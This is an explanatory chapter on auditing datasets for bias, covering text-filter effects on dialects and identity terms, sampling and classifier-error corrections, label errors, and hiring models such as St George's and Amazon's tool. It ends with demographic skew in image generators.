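*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares four filters, including C4's word list, on sentences from a 2024 web crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the word list flagged 76.8% of those that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. The figures were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. The word list therefore accounts for a larger share of the flags on transgender people and women. But the rates are high because they leave out sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't show how much more likely a sentence about either group is to be flagged in the first place. The paper reports no similar gaps for the other three filters, and a list of slurs flagged mentions of cisgender people slightly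 more often.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That figure does not apply to flagged text in general, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

An auditor of an image dataset may not have the same images the model was trained on. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs that its makers released as a table of links. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the web, so an auditor who does this a few years later will miss any that have since disappeared.

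### How many items to check

Nobody can read 365 million documents, so an auditor draws a random sample. The number of items needed is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where *p* is the share the auditor expects to find, *d* is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a share of about 10% and a margin of 2 points, this gives 865 items. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many, about 3,460. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula, so 865 items are enough for a million documents or for a billion.

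A sample of 865 is too small to answer some of the auditor's questions. Only about 87 of the 865 will belong to the group, so an estimate of the share of its members labeled "hired" can have a margin of error of more than 10 points either way. Very small groups may not appear at all. Dodge and colleagues' classifier classified 0.07% of C4 as African American English. A sample of 865 documents from C4 would contain 0.6 of these on average, and there is a 55% chance that it would contain none.

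The formula also assumes that the auditor picks each item separately. Deas and colleagues examined 12 text collections and sampled the largest ones by taking whole files. Even with 176 million documents from a collection called RedPajama-v2, they could estimate the share of African American English only as 0.18%, give or take 0.09 percentage points. Picking the same number of documents one at a time would have given a margin about a hundredth of that size. Documents in the same file are probably alike, in which case taking more of them adds little information.

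### When a program marks the attributes

People can mark 865 items by hand. For millions, auditors use a classifier, and its mistakes can swamp a small group. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a dataset, and a classifier finds 90% of its members but wrongly marks 5% of everyone else. The share it reports will be

$$0.90\times 5\%+0.05\times 95\%=4.5\%+4.75\%=9.25\%$$

The group appears almost twice as large as it is, and more than half of the items marked as belonging to it are mislabeled. This happens because the rest of the dataset is 19 times as large as the group, so even a low error rate there adds many false members.

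An auditor who knows both error rates can undo the damage. If *q* is the reported share, *s* the share of members that the classifier finds, and *f* the share of others that it wrongly marks, the true share is

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With the figures above, this is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5%. But the result is sensitive to *f*. If the classifier marks only 3% of the others, a reported 9.25% means a true share of 7.2%. Error rates from another dataset may therefore mislead, so the auditor should check a random sample of this one by hand, including items that the classifier did not mark.

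Deas and colleagues carried out part of such a check. Three native speakers of African American English read texts from C4 that a classifier had assigned to that variety. They found features of African American English in 45% of the texts to which the classifier had given a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those given at least 90%, so the error rate was highest where the classifier's probabilities were highest. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Weighting each probability range by its number of documents gives an estimate that the readers would have confirmed about 42% of the roughly 60,000 texts with a probability of at least 50%.

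That suggests even the tiny counts of African American English are too high. But the readers saw only texts the classifier had marked, so they could not tell how many it had missed, a figure the correction formula also requires.

The same problem affects the 42% removal rate for C4's word list, because Dodge and colleagues used the same classifier. Some of the removed text labeled African American English must have been lists of names and search terms. Deas and colleagues also used a separate program that detects grammatical features such as "He be driving". It found all of these features less often after the word filter than before. So the filter very likely does remove African American English disproportionately, but the exact rate is doubtful.

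Even a correct count can include poor material. The readers thought 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of African American English were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and others were social media posts by companies imitating the style. Adding more text of this kind would raise the count without teaching a model how people talk.

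### Captions that name no place

Sometimes the attribute is missing from most of the data. Basu and colleagues wanted to know which countries the pictures in three large training sets come from, but web pictures rarely carry a reliable record of this. They used a language model to identify the country from place names in the captions. On 5,000 captions the researchers had labeled themselves, about 91% of the countries the model named were right, and it found about 93% of those it should have found.

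They applied this to pictures of 20 common things, such as houses, roads and flags. Of the English captions that named a place, 48% named the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% named somewhere in Africa, and 1.8% named somewhere in South America. But more than half of the captions named no place. In Re-LAION, one of the three sets, 83% of the captions about kitchens and 20% of those about flags named none. Captions that placed the picture in Africa were therefore only about 1.7% of the total, and Africa's true share could be anything above that, depending on where the pictures without a named place come from. Americans writing for Americans may well leave out the country, in which case the American share is too low.

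Basu and colleagues also use real data to show how much the choice of reference matters. In Re-LAION, the number of captions per country correlates strongly with the size of the country's economy (0.84) and only weakly with its population (0.26). They then compared pictures of eight kinds of object with estimates of how many of those objects each country has. More than half of the countries had too few pictures of mountains, while 71% had too many of jewelry.

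South America's share varied greatly with the language of the captions, and was 26.4% for Re-LAION's Spanish captions. A developer who wants more South American pictures could begin by collecting images with Spanish captions.

The number of pictures also does not reliably indicate their variety. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION, but its pictures are more alike, mostly of mountains, views and bridges. Across countries, the correlation between the number of pictures and their variety was a moderate 0.54.

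### Measuring what occurs together

The usual measure of association is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pictures, each showing one person. Women appear in 4,000 of them, and 500 pictures have the caption "nurse". If captions and gender were unrelated, about 200 of the nurses would be women. If 400 are women, the ratio of actual to expected is 2, and the PMI, which is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, is 1. For men, chance would give 300 nurses and the dataset has 100, so the PMI is log₂(1/3), or about −1.6. A PMI of zero means the two things occur together exactly as often as chance would give.

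PMI is unreliable for rare words. If only one picture has the caption "glassblower" and it shows a woman, the PMI is log₂(2.5), or 1.3, which is higher than for "nurse" with its 400 pictures. Auditors therefore usually ignore pairs below some minimum count.

A high PMI also doesn't by itself show that a dataset is skewed. In the example, 80% of the nurses are women. If 80% of the country's nurses are women too, the dataset matches that reference exactly, and any remaining dispute is about whether that is the right reference, as with the image search for "CEO".

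Dodge and colleagues used PMI to measure how strongly mentions of different identities were associated with removal by C4's word list. Of the 22 kinds of mention they tested, words for sexual orientation, such as "gay" and "heterosexual", had the strongest association. For ethnic groups they used a simpler measure, the share of positive words among all the emotionally charged words in the same paragraph. This share was 73.2% for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was 7.5 percentage points overall, but 4.5 in New York Times articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles, so the mix of sources affects which associations a model can learn. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a study of image data, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues found that men and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern were disproportionately linked with crime.

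### Checking the categories and the labels

Counts are meaningful only if the categories make sense. The full ImageNet had 2,832 categories for people, which, like its dog breeds, came from WordNet. For *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, some of whom had helped create ImageNet, asked 12 graduate students to flag any category that was offensive or might offend when applied to a stranger's photograph. The students flagged 1,593 categories, which contained about 600,000 pictures.

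Crowd workers then rated how easily they could picture each of the remaining 1,239 categories on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 158 scored 4 or more. Nobody can see from a photograph that someone is a philanthropist, for example. Such categories had filled up anyway, because a search engine always returns some pictures. A search for people from the Bahamas brings up traditional costumes, and labelers asked whether the picture shows a Bahamian tend to say yes.

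The students all came from one department, and some of the ratings are odd ("daughter" scored a perfect 5). But the audit found a problem that accuracy figures would have hidden. A classifier recognized the category "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, with 89% accuracy because the pictures mostly showed ancient objects, some with no person in them.

Individual labels can be wrong even when the categories are sensible. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten widely used test sets, the examples researchers use to evaluate a finished model. They compared each label with the prediction of a model that had not learned from that label, and flagged the examples where the two clearly disagreed. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random selection of them in the two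 largest sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong unless at least three of the five workers agreed with it.

About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10.1% for a set of quick sketches. These rates are minimums because nobody checked the examples that the model did not flag.

For ImageNet the rate was 5.8%, far above the 0.3% that Russakovsky and colleagues found. Part of the gap comes from how errors were defined. Of the 2,916 pictures counted as errors, workers accepted both the original label and the model's suggestion for 597, and reached no majority on 598. Without these, the rate is still 3.4%. The two groups checked different pictures, and crowd workers may know less about dog breeds than the contest's organizers, but an error rate clearly depends a good deal on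 who does the checking.

This method is poor at finding label bias. It flags labels to which a model assigns a low probability, but a model trained on consistently unfair labels learns to predict them. If managers always rate women lower, the model learns to predict low ratings for women, and the method flags none of them. To detect the bias, someone has to compare the labels with separate evidence, such as how well the people did at work.

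### Is it fair to sort people by appearance?

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made counting people by appearance a standard part of such audits. It examined two collections of faces that researchers used to test face analysis programs, sorting the faces into two genders and six skin types. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of the other, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still score well on either.

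Critics object that this sorting is itself biased. The person doing it assigns people to categories from photographs, using categories that leave some people out, and may be influenced by the stereotypes under investigation. Someone who expects nurses to be women may label unclear photographs of nurses as women, which would exaggerate the association. Using a program instead does not help much, because it learned from people's judgments.

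The objection is reasonable, because people disagree even on simpler judgments. Basu and colleagues' crowd workers agreed only 84% of the time about whether a picture showed a given object, such as a house. Deas and colleagues' three readers mostly agreed on whether a text contained African American English, but they agreed no more often than chance on whether the text reinforced stereotypes.

Yang and colleagues had workers label perceived gender, with "unsure" as a third option, and sort skin color into three broad groups instead of labeling race. At least two workers had to agree on each label. The team did not use face-detection software, which might have missed some groups more than others. They decided not to publish the labels for individual pictures, but planned to let users choose a target mix for a category and receive a matching selection.

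These precautions limit the harm, but such a count still measures only how people look to the annotators. That is arguably the right measure for an image generator, because viewers also see only appearance. For hiring records, an auditor should instead use what applicants said about themselves. Dodge and colleagues considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to guess who wrote each text, so they classified the variety of English instead. Refusing to sort people at all would avoid the objection, but then nobody could have found that one collection of faces was 86% light-skinned.

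Asking people about themselves raises a legal problem in Europe, where data on matters such as ethnicity and health have special protection. The AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. This exception used to be in Article 10(5), which van Bekkum (2024) examined in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. The 2026 amendment moved it to a new Article 4a. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, developers of high-risk systems may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not share them with others, record why they needed them, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Developers of other systems may use the exception on the same conditions, but it does not oblige them to look for bias.

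### Datasheets

Much of an audit consists of reconstructing things that the makers knew and did not write down. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset should come with written answers to a standard list of questions, as electronic components come with a sheet of their properties. The maker has to write down:

- why the dataset exists and who paid for it
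- what each example consists of, what is missing, and whether the whole is a sample of something larger
- whether it identifies groups such as age or gender, and how large each group is
- how and when the makers collected the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people in the data consented
- how the makers cleaned, filtered and labeled the data, and whether they kept the original version
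- what the dataset is suitable for and what nobody should use it for
- who will maintain it and correct errors

A datasheet has no legal force, unlike the summaries that some newer disclosure laws require. Dataset makers have to complete one only if an employer, a journal or a customer insists on it. Their answers may be wrong, and makers of datasets collected from the web often cannot answer the questions. Dodge and colleagues note that nobody knows who wrote most of the text in these datasets, and that makers rarely document large ones thoroughly.

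In "Documenting Large Webtext Corpora", Dodge and colleagues recommend that makers of web collections describe the sources, the included text, and the text that the filters removed. They also published C4 with and without its filters. Comparing these versions revealed how often the filters removed text in different varieties of English, which could not be calculated from the finished collection alone.

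## Hiring models trained on past decisions

A company that trains a hiring model usually starts from its own records of who applied and what happened to them. The label may be a single word, such as "hired" or "rejected", but several people's decisions can lie behind it. Whether the model repeats an old prejudice depends largely on which of those decisions the label records. (General language models used as screeners are a separate case, because the employer cannot see what they learned from.)

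### What "rejected" can mean

A "rejected" label may mean that a recruiter disliked the résumé, that an interviewer disliked the applicant, or that the applicant turned the company down. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Of these applicants, 5.4% got an interview, 1.1% got an offer and 0.6% took the job. If the company labeled everyone it didn't hire "rejected", about 95% of those labels would come from recruiters who had seen only an online application. Nearly half of the people who received an offer would also be labeled "rejected", because they declined it.

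To check a label, an auditor can pick a few dozen records and trace each one through the company's files. The auditor needs to know who made the decision, what that person had seen, and whether anyone later found out if it was right. Often nobody did, because a company rarely learns how the people it turned away would have performed.

The developer's choice of what the model predicts also matters. According to Li and colleagues, developers commonly train a model to predict whether a recruiter would grant an interview. Another common choice is to predict who gets hired, counting everyone who was never interviewed as a failure. Both methods treat the recruiter's opinion of an applicant as a fact about the applicant.

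### The admissions program at St George's

The medical school mentioned earlier, whose program reproduced the discrimination in its past admissions, was St George's in London. In the 1970s, it rejected about three quarters of its applicants on the written form alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the people who read the forms, wanted to save time and make the selection more consistent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, then wrote a program to mimic their choices. Franglen wrote and adjusted the scoring rules himself, so this was not machine learning in today's sense, but the program served the same purpose as a model trained on the label "interviewed".

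In 1979 the school ran the program alongside the human selectors. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports a 90–95% correlation between their gradings and the program's. By 1982, the program was doing all of the initial selection.

The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. The program could penalize an applicant 15 points for a non-European name, and it penalized women 3 points on average. *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes how Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found out. In November 1986 he walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was processing applications. At Collier's request, Evans entered one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19, which was good enough for an interview.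 When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. Higher scores were evidently worse, and the 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality. The commission concluded that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race. According to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), the commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven. The school later offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

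The 1979 trial could not have revealed the problem, because it used the selectors' own gradings as the standard. If prejudice kept 60 of 2,000 applicants (3%) from getting interviews, and the number of interviews was fixed, another 60 people got interviews in their place. A program without the prejudice would then have disagreed with the selectors about up to 6% of applicants. It would have agreed with them about 94% of the time, no better than a program that copied the prejudice and made a few random mistakes. A school that wanted the closest match would have had a reason to prefer the prejudiced version.

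Counting the students at St George's would not have revealed the bias either. About 12% had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and black and Asian students seemed well represented in every year, according to *Figure it out* in Times Higher Education. The students needed to be compared with the applicants, but nobody had recorded the applicants' race. The commission therefore recommended adding a question about race to the national application form.

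Some people at the school had known for years. Evans raised the matter in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. An internal review also noticed that the program used names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured the reviewers that these rules came from data on previous admissions and would make only a marginal difference. That should have worried them, because it meant that the selectors had been using names and birthplaces too.

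### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's case is more famous than St George's but much less well documented. Most of what the public knows comes from a Reuters article, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

In 2014, a team in Amazon's Edinburgh office reportedly began building a tool that rated job candidates from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Those résumés had been submitted over ten years, mostly by men.

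By 2015 Amazon had realized that the ratings for software developers and other technical staff were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and also marked down graduates of two women's colleges that the sources did not name. They gave little weight to programming skills that most applicants listed and, according to only one person, favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

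Amazon edited the models to treat these terms neutrally, but the sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people and its results were close to random.

Amazon declined to discuss the tool's problems but said its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but did not rely solely on them, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them.

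Dastin does not say what the labels were. Goodman, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, argues that such a tool reproduces the existing workforce, and that "presumably" few Amazon engineers had attended the women's colleges. This is a plausible guess about the training data.

The missing detail affects the usual explanation, that the tool penalized women because most of the résumés came from men. Suppose 10,000 people apply, the company hires 10% of the men and 10% of the women, and 200 résumés contain the word "women's". Twenty of those 200 people will be among the 1,000 hired. In a model trained to separate the hired from the rejected, the word will make no difference, however few women there are. But a model that looks for résumés resembling those of past hires may mark the word down as unusual, because it appears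 on only 2% of the past hires' résumés.

If Amazon used hiring decisions as labels, the penalty suggests that its recruiters had hired fewer of the people with "women's" on their résumés. If it searched for résumés like those of its existing staff, the penalty could have appeared even if its recruiters were fair. The team wanted a program that would search the web for people worth recruiting, which fits the second method slightly better, but Dastin's article does not settle which one Amazon used.

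### Five verbs instead of a gender column

Amazon's attempted fix shows that information about gender is generally hard to remove. The name of a women's college is an obvious proxy that someone reading through the features would probably spot, but many weak proxies together can do more damage.

In the invented record of 1,000 applicants from earlier, the company hired 240 of 800 men (30%) and 20 of 200 women (10%). Suppose five verbs each appear on half of the men's résumés and a quarter of the women's, independently of one another. The recruiters ignored the verbs, so the chance of being hired was 30% for men and 10% for women, whether or not they used them. The developer deletes the gender column and trains a model on the number of these verbs in each résumé.

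| Verbs used | Men | Women | Predicted chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 47 | 16.9% |
| 1 | 125 | 79 | 22.3% |
| 2 | 250 | 53 | 26.5% |
| 3 | 250 | 18 | 28.7% |
| 4 | 125 | 3 | 29.5% |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 30.0% |

One verb alone would make little difference: the model would predict 28% for people who used it and 25% for people who didn't. With all five verbs, the predictions cover most of the range between the women's 10% and the men's 30%. If the company interviews the 100 applicants with the highest predictions, it will interview all 25 who used five verbs and 75 of the 128 who used four. About two of the 100 will be women, although women are 20% of the applicants. If the company hadn't deleted the gender column, none would be women.

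Removing one of the verbs leaves four, and a real résumé contains hundreds of words. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, point out that if the remaining features reveal group membership perfectly, deleting group membership from the data changes nothing. If they reveal it only partly, the effect of deletion on each group is hard to predict.

### Two histories behind one table

The record of 1,000 applicants has a more basic limit, which no choice of features can overcome. It doesn't show how many of the rejected applicants were suited to the job. Suppose the company hired only suited people, and 30% of the men were suited. The record would be the same whether 30% or 10% of the women were suited. At 30%, there were 60 suited women, and the company turned down 40 of them. At 10%, there were 20, and the company hired them all.

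The table is the same in both cases because a rejected woman gets the same label whether or not she was suited to the job. No count based on the table can therefore show which history produced it. A developer who reweighted the records until both groups had the same hiring rate would correct the bias in one case and introduce a false pattern in the other.

Someone has to bring in evidence from outside the hiring data. Experienced staff could judge a sample of the old applications again with names and other signs of gender removed, or the company could interview some of the people it would normally reject. It could also track what happens to rejected applicants. *A Brave New World of Hiring* tracked applicants and found that an AI assessment predicted their later success in employment substantially better than human recruiters did. But later employment also depends on other employers, who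 may share the same prejudices.

### When the label is later performance

An employer can avoid copying its recruiters' opinions by training a model on how well people did once they had the job. But only the people who were hired have a performance record, which is known as the selective labels problem. Rambachan and Roth show that a model trained on such records can reverse the recruiters' bias.

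Suppose 100 men and 100 women have identical résumés, but a manager meets them and forms an accurate impression of each that nobody writes down. In each group, 30 people are strong candidates with a 90% chance of doing well, 40 are middling with a 60% chance, and 30 are weak with a 20% chance. Overall, 57% of each group would do well. The manager hires the strong and middling men, but only the strong women. Of the 70 men hired, 51 do well, and so do 27 of the 30 women hired. A model's prediction for someone with this résumé depends on the label and on which applicants it learns from.

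| Label | Examples used | Prediction for men | Prediction for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | All applicants | 70% | 30% |
| Hired and did well | All applicants | 51% | 27% |
| Did well | Hired applicants only | 73% | 90% |

With either of the first two labels, the model copies the manager's bias. With the third it favors women, because only the best of them got in. Rambachan and Roth express the prediction from the third label as a sum:

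$$E[Y\mid \text{hired}]=\mu+E[u\mid u\ge T]$$

Here *Y* is 1 if the person does well and 0 otherwise, and μ is the chance of doing well for everybody with this résumé, 57% in the example. The manager's private impression raises or lowers an individual's chance by *u*, and *T* is the lowest *u* that the manager accepts. Raising *T* raises the average *u* among those hired. The prediction is 57 + 16 = 73% for men and 57 + 33 = 90% for women. A more prejudiced manager would set a higher threshold *T* for women, which would make the model more favorable to them.

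The result depends on three conditions. The model must learn the outcome only from the people who were selected. The manager must in effect hold one group to a higher standard, out of dislike or misperception. The manager must also know something useful that is not in the data. If the manager had seen only the résumé, the hired men and women in this example would have done equally well on average, and the reversal would not have occurred.

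Rambachan and Roth also assume that nobody distorts the measure of performance, which is doubtful for an employer that discriminates when hiring. If supervisors in the example overlooked more than about 19% of the women's successes, the prediction for women would fall below the 73% for men and the reversal would disappear.

To illustrate the theory, Rambachan and Roth used records of police stops in New York from 2008 to 2013, which included more than 350,000 searches. A biased officer searches Black people on weaker suspicion, so the additional searches find contraband less often. The researchers selectively removed searches from the data to create different degrees of bias. As the bias increased, a model trained on what the searches found put fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while models trained on the decision to search put more of them there. This confirms the arithmetic on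 realistic data, but because the researchers built in the kind of bias that the theory describes, it does not show that real officers or hiring managers are biased in that way.

A reversed bias is still a bias. Both predictions in the example are too high, but the prediction for women is further from the truth. If a company had instead lowered its bar for a group, the same mechanism would work against that group.

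### Inconsistent recruiters

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, finds another way for a model to improve on the people it learned from. It works only if recruiters are inconsistent, but it works even with the label "interviewed and passed", which counts everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure.

Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two applicants to interview. One is from group A, whose members pass the interview 60% of the time, and the other is from group B, whose members pass 20% of the time. The recruiter is prejudiced against group A but, depending on mood, picks its applicant in 30% of cases. In the records, the applicant from group A is interviewed and passes in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of cases, against 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% for group B. A model that chooses the group with the higher figure will pick group A every time.

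If the recruiter picks the better group in only 10% of cases, the figures become 6% and 18%. The model will then never choose the better group, which is worse than the recruiter did. In general, the model corrects the bias only if

$$q>\frac{p_0}{p_0+p_1}$$

where *q* is how often the recruiter picks the better group, *p*<sub>1</sub> is that group's pass rate and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the other's. With pass rates of 60% and 20%, *q* has to exceed 25%. With 60% and 50% it has to exceed 45%, so a model can correct a small error only if recruiters were choosing almost at random.

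Cowgill tested this at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications, labeled by whether the applicant received an offer. Over about a year, the model scored some 40,000 new applicants and estimated that roughly 800 had at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these 800, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, while recruiters screened the rest as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

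Recruiters would have interviewed about half of the 800 anyway. Another 30% got interviews only because of the draw. The recruiters would have rejected them, mostly for lack of qualifications. Of this second group, 37% passed the interview and received an offer. Its members were 14% more likely to pass than the applicants whom both the model and the recruiters selected, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive on measures that Cowgill calls rudimentary, such as lines of code.

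The model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, and people without elite degrees, referrals or previous experience. The gains were largest among applicants whom recruiters seldom chose but judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. Because chance decided who got the extra interviews, this is strong evidence that some of the people whom recruiters rejected were good enough, which the table of 1,000 applicants could not show. But the evidence comes from one job at one company, in a draft that leaves several comparison figures blank. The interviewers' verdicts served as the label, so the model would have learned any bias in them.

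Cowgill also warns against judging a model by its internal weights. A model can mark down inexperienced applicants and still help them if recruiters had marked them down more. Likewise, the penalty that Amazon's tool put on the word "women's" shows that the tool was biased, but not whether women would have done better or worse with Amazon's recruiters.

### Giving unfamiliar applicants a chance

Li and colleagues studied a model that deliberately selects applicants it has little data about. They trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then used each to select whom to interview from the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. The company had already made its decisions, so this was a simulation based on its records.

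Both models learned only from people who had been interviewed, and the label was whether they were hired. The standard model chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score}=\hat p+1.96\,B$$

where *p̂* is the predicted chance of being hired and *B* grows as the applicant's features become less like those in the training data. For example, a familiar kind of applicant with a predicted chance of 12% and a *B* of 1 point scores about 14. An unusual applicant with 9% and a *B* of 5 points scores about 19 and gets the interview. The company then finds out whether the low estimate was right.

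| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share of interviews | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of the applicants. The standard model gave them less than half the share of interviews that the recruiters did, but gave women a larger share. A model can therefore correct a bias against one group while worsening the position of another, using the same data and label for both.

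The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because many of the people they chose had never been interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred those people's chances from similar applicants who had. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data don't show. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters had no useful knowledge beyond the data.

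This may also explain why the standard model did not favor Black and Hispanic applicants, as Rambachan and Roth's argument might suggest it would. One of the conditions for bias reversal was missing. The model also had few examples to learn from, since Black and Hispanic people made up under 5% of roughly 530 hires, or fewer than 27 people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the managers who made the hiring decisions may also have been biased. There were too few performance ratings to check this properly, though in the small sample available, the applicants whom recruiters favored were less likely to get top ratings.

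Li and colleagues also tried hiding race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model. The Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell from 24% to 14%, and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. The model had given Asian applicants a smaller bonus because there were many of them. With race hidden, their less common education and work histories counted for more. The researchers also made the standard model choose each group in proportion to its share of the applicants, and only about 10% of the people it chose would have been hired. Applications arrived continuously, so the quota forced the model to fill places from whoever had applied recently.

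The bonus shrinks as the model learns more, so the exploring model would keep choosing more Black and Hispanic applicants only if enough of them succeeded. Their share of its selections did not clearly decline over the 16 months, but that is a short time, and the model could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed.

### Whether the records contain anything to learn from

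A model trained to predict recruiters' decisions will copy their bias, as happened at St George's. A model trained on a later outcome may do better, provided the people who judge the outcome are fair and some members of the disadvantaged group got far enough to be judged. If recruiters rejected every applicant of a certain kind, the records contain no evidence that the rejections were wrong.

Before building a model, a company can check how much its recruiters disagree by giving the same applications to several of them without showing them one another's decisions. If they disagree a good deal, the company has probably hired some people whom most of its recruiters would reject, and a model can learn from how those people performed. If they agree closely, the records may look reliable and predict new decisions very well, but in Cowgill's theory a model is most likely to preserve a bias in this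 case.

When a model trained on inconsistent recruiters' decisions replaces those recruiters, it rejects the same kinds of people every time. The next model, trained on the first model's decisions, will have less variation to learn from unless the company keeps interviewing some applicants the first model would reject.

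## Tracing skewed pictures back to the training data

To find out why a hiring program rejects women, an auditor can trace the "rejected" labels in its training data to the people who made those decisions. Skew in a picture generator is harder to trace, because the generator learns from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures and its developers add other parts and settings that also affect the output. If a generator draws nine men for every woman when asked for an engineer, the training pictures are an obvious possible cause, but an auditor still has to check that they show the same skew and that nothing added later produced it.

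### Learning to remove noise

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from pictures with captions, usually the short descriptions that web pages attach to their images. The usual method is diffusion, which Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The training program takes a picture and mixes it with random noise:

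$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here *x*<sub>0</sub> is the original picture, ε is the noise, and ᾱ<sub>t</sub> shrinks from about 1 to about 0 as the step number *t* rises, so the picture gradually disappears. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and predicts the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, gives the network the user's prompt in place of a caption, and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

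For any caption, a diffusion model that learned perfectly would generate pictures in the same proportions as the training pictures with that caption, so any difference needs an explanation.

Skew can also come from data other than the captioned pictures. A text encoder first turns the prompt into numbers, and developers often take the encoder ready-made from another model. The early versions of Stable Diffusion use the encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, and OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* explains that if the encoder already places "doctor" close to "man", the skew is there before the generator draws anything. It also suggests that the stage that compresses pictures may contribute by discarding details such as particular skin tones.

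### Generators in 2023 and 2026

Early audits mostly compared generated images with the real workforce. Naik and Nushi (2023) found that only 8 of 43 occupations came out within 5 percentage points of the US figures, according to *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*. Bianchi and colleagues (2023) reported that images generated from prompts about occupations and traits exaggerated existing gaps between groups, and that the prompt "a person stealing" produced people with dark skin. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing images with the real world doesn't show whether a model exaggerated the skew in its training data or just copied it.

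More recent generators are still heavily skewed, though not all in the same direction. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for photorealistic pictures of "a person" and three similar phrases, 400 times each. A face analysis program then classified the people shown.

| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
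|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% |

The program classified 96.4% of all the people as White. With GPT, changing "a human being" to "someone" raised the share of women by 72 percentage points, so an auditor who tried only one of these phrases could have reported a skew toward men or toward women, depending on the phrase.

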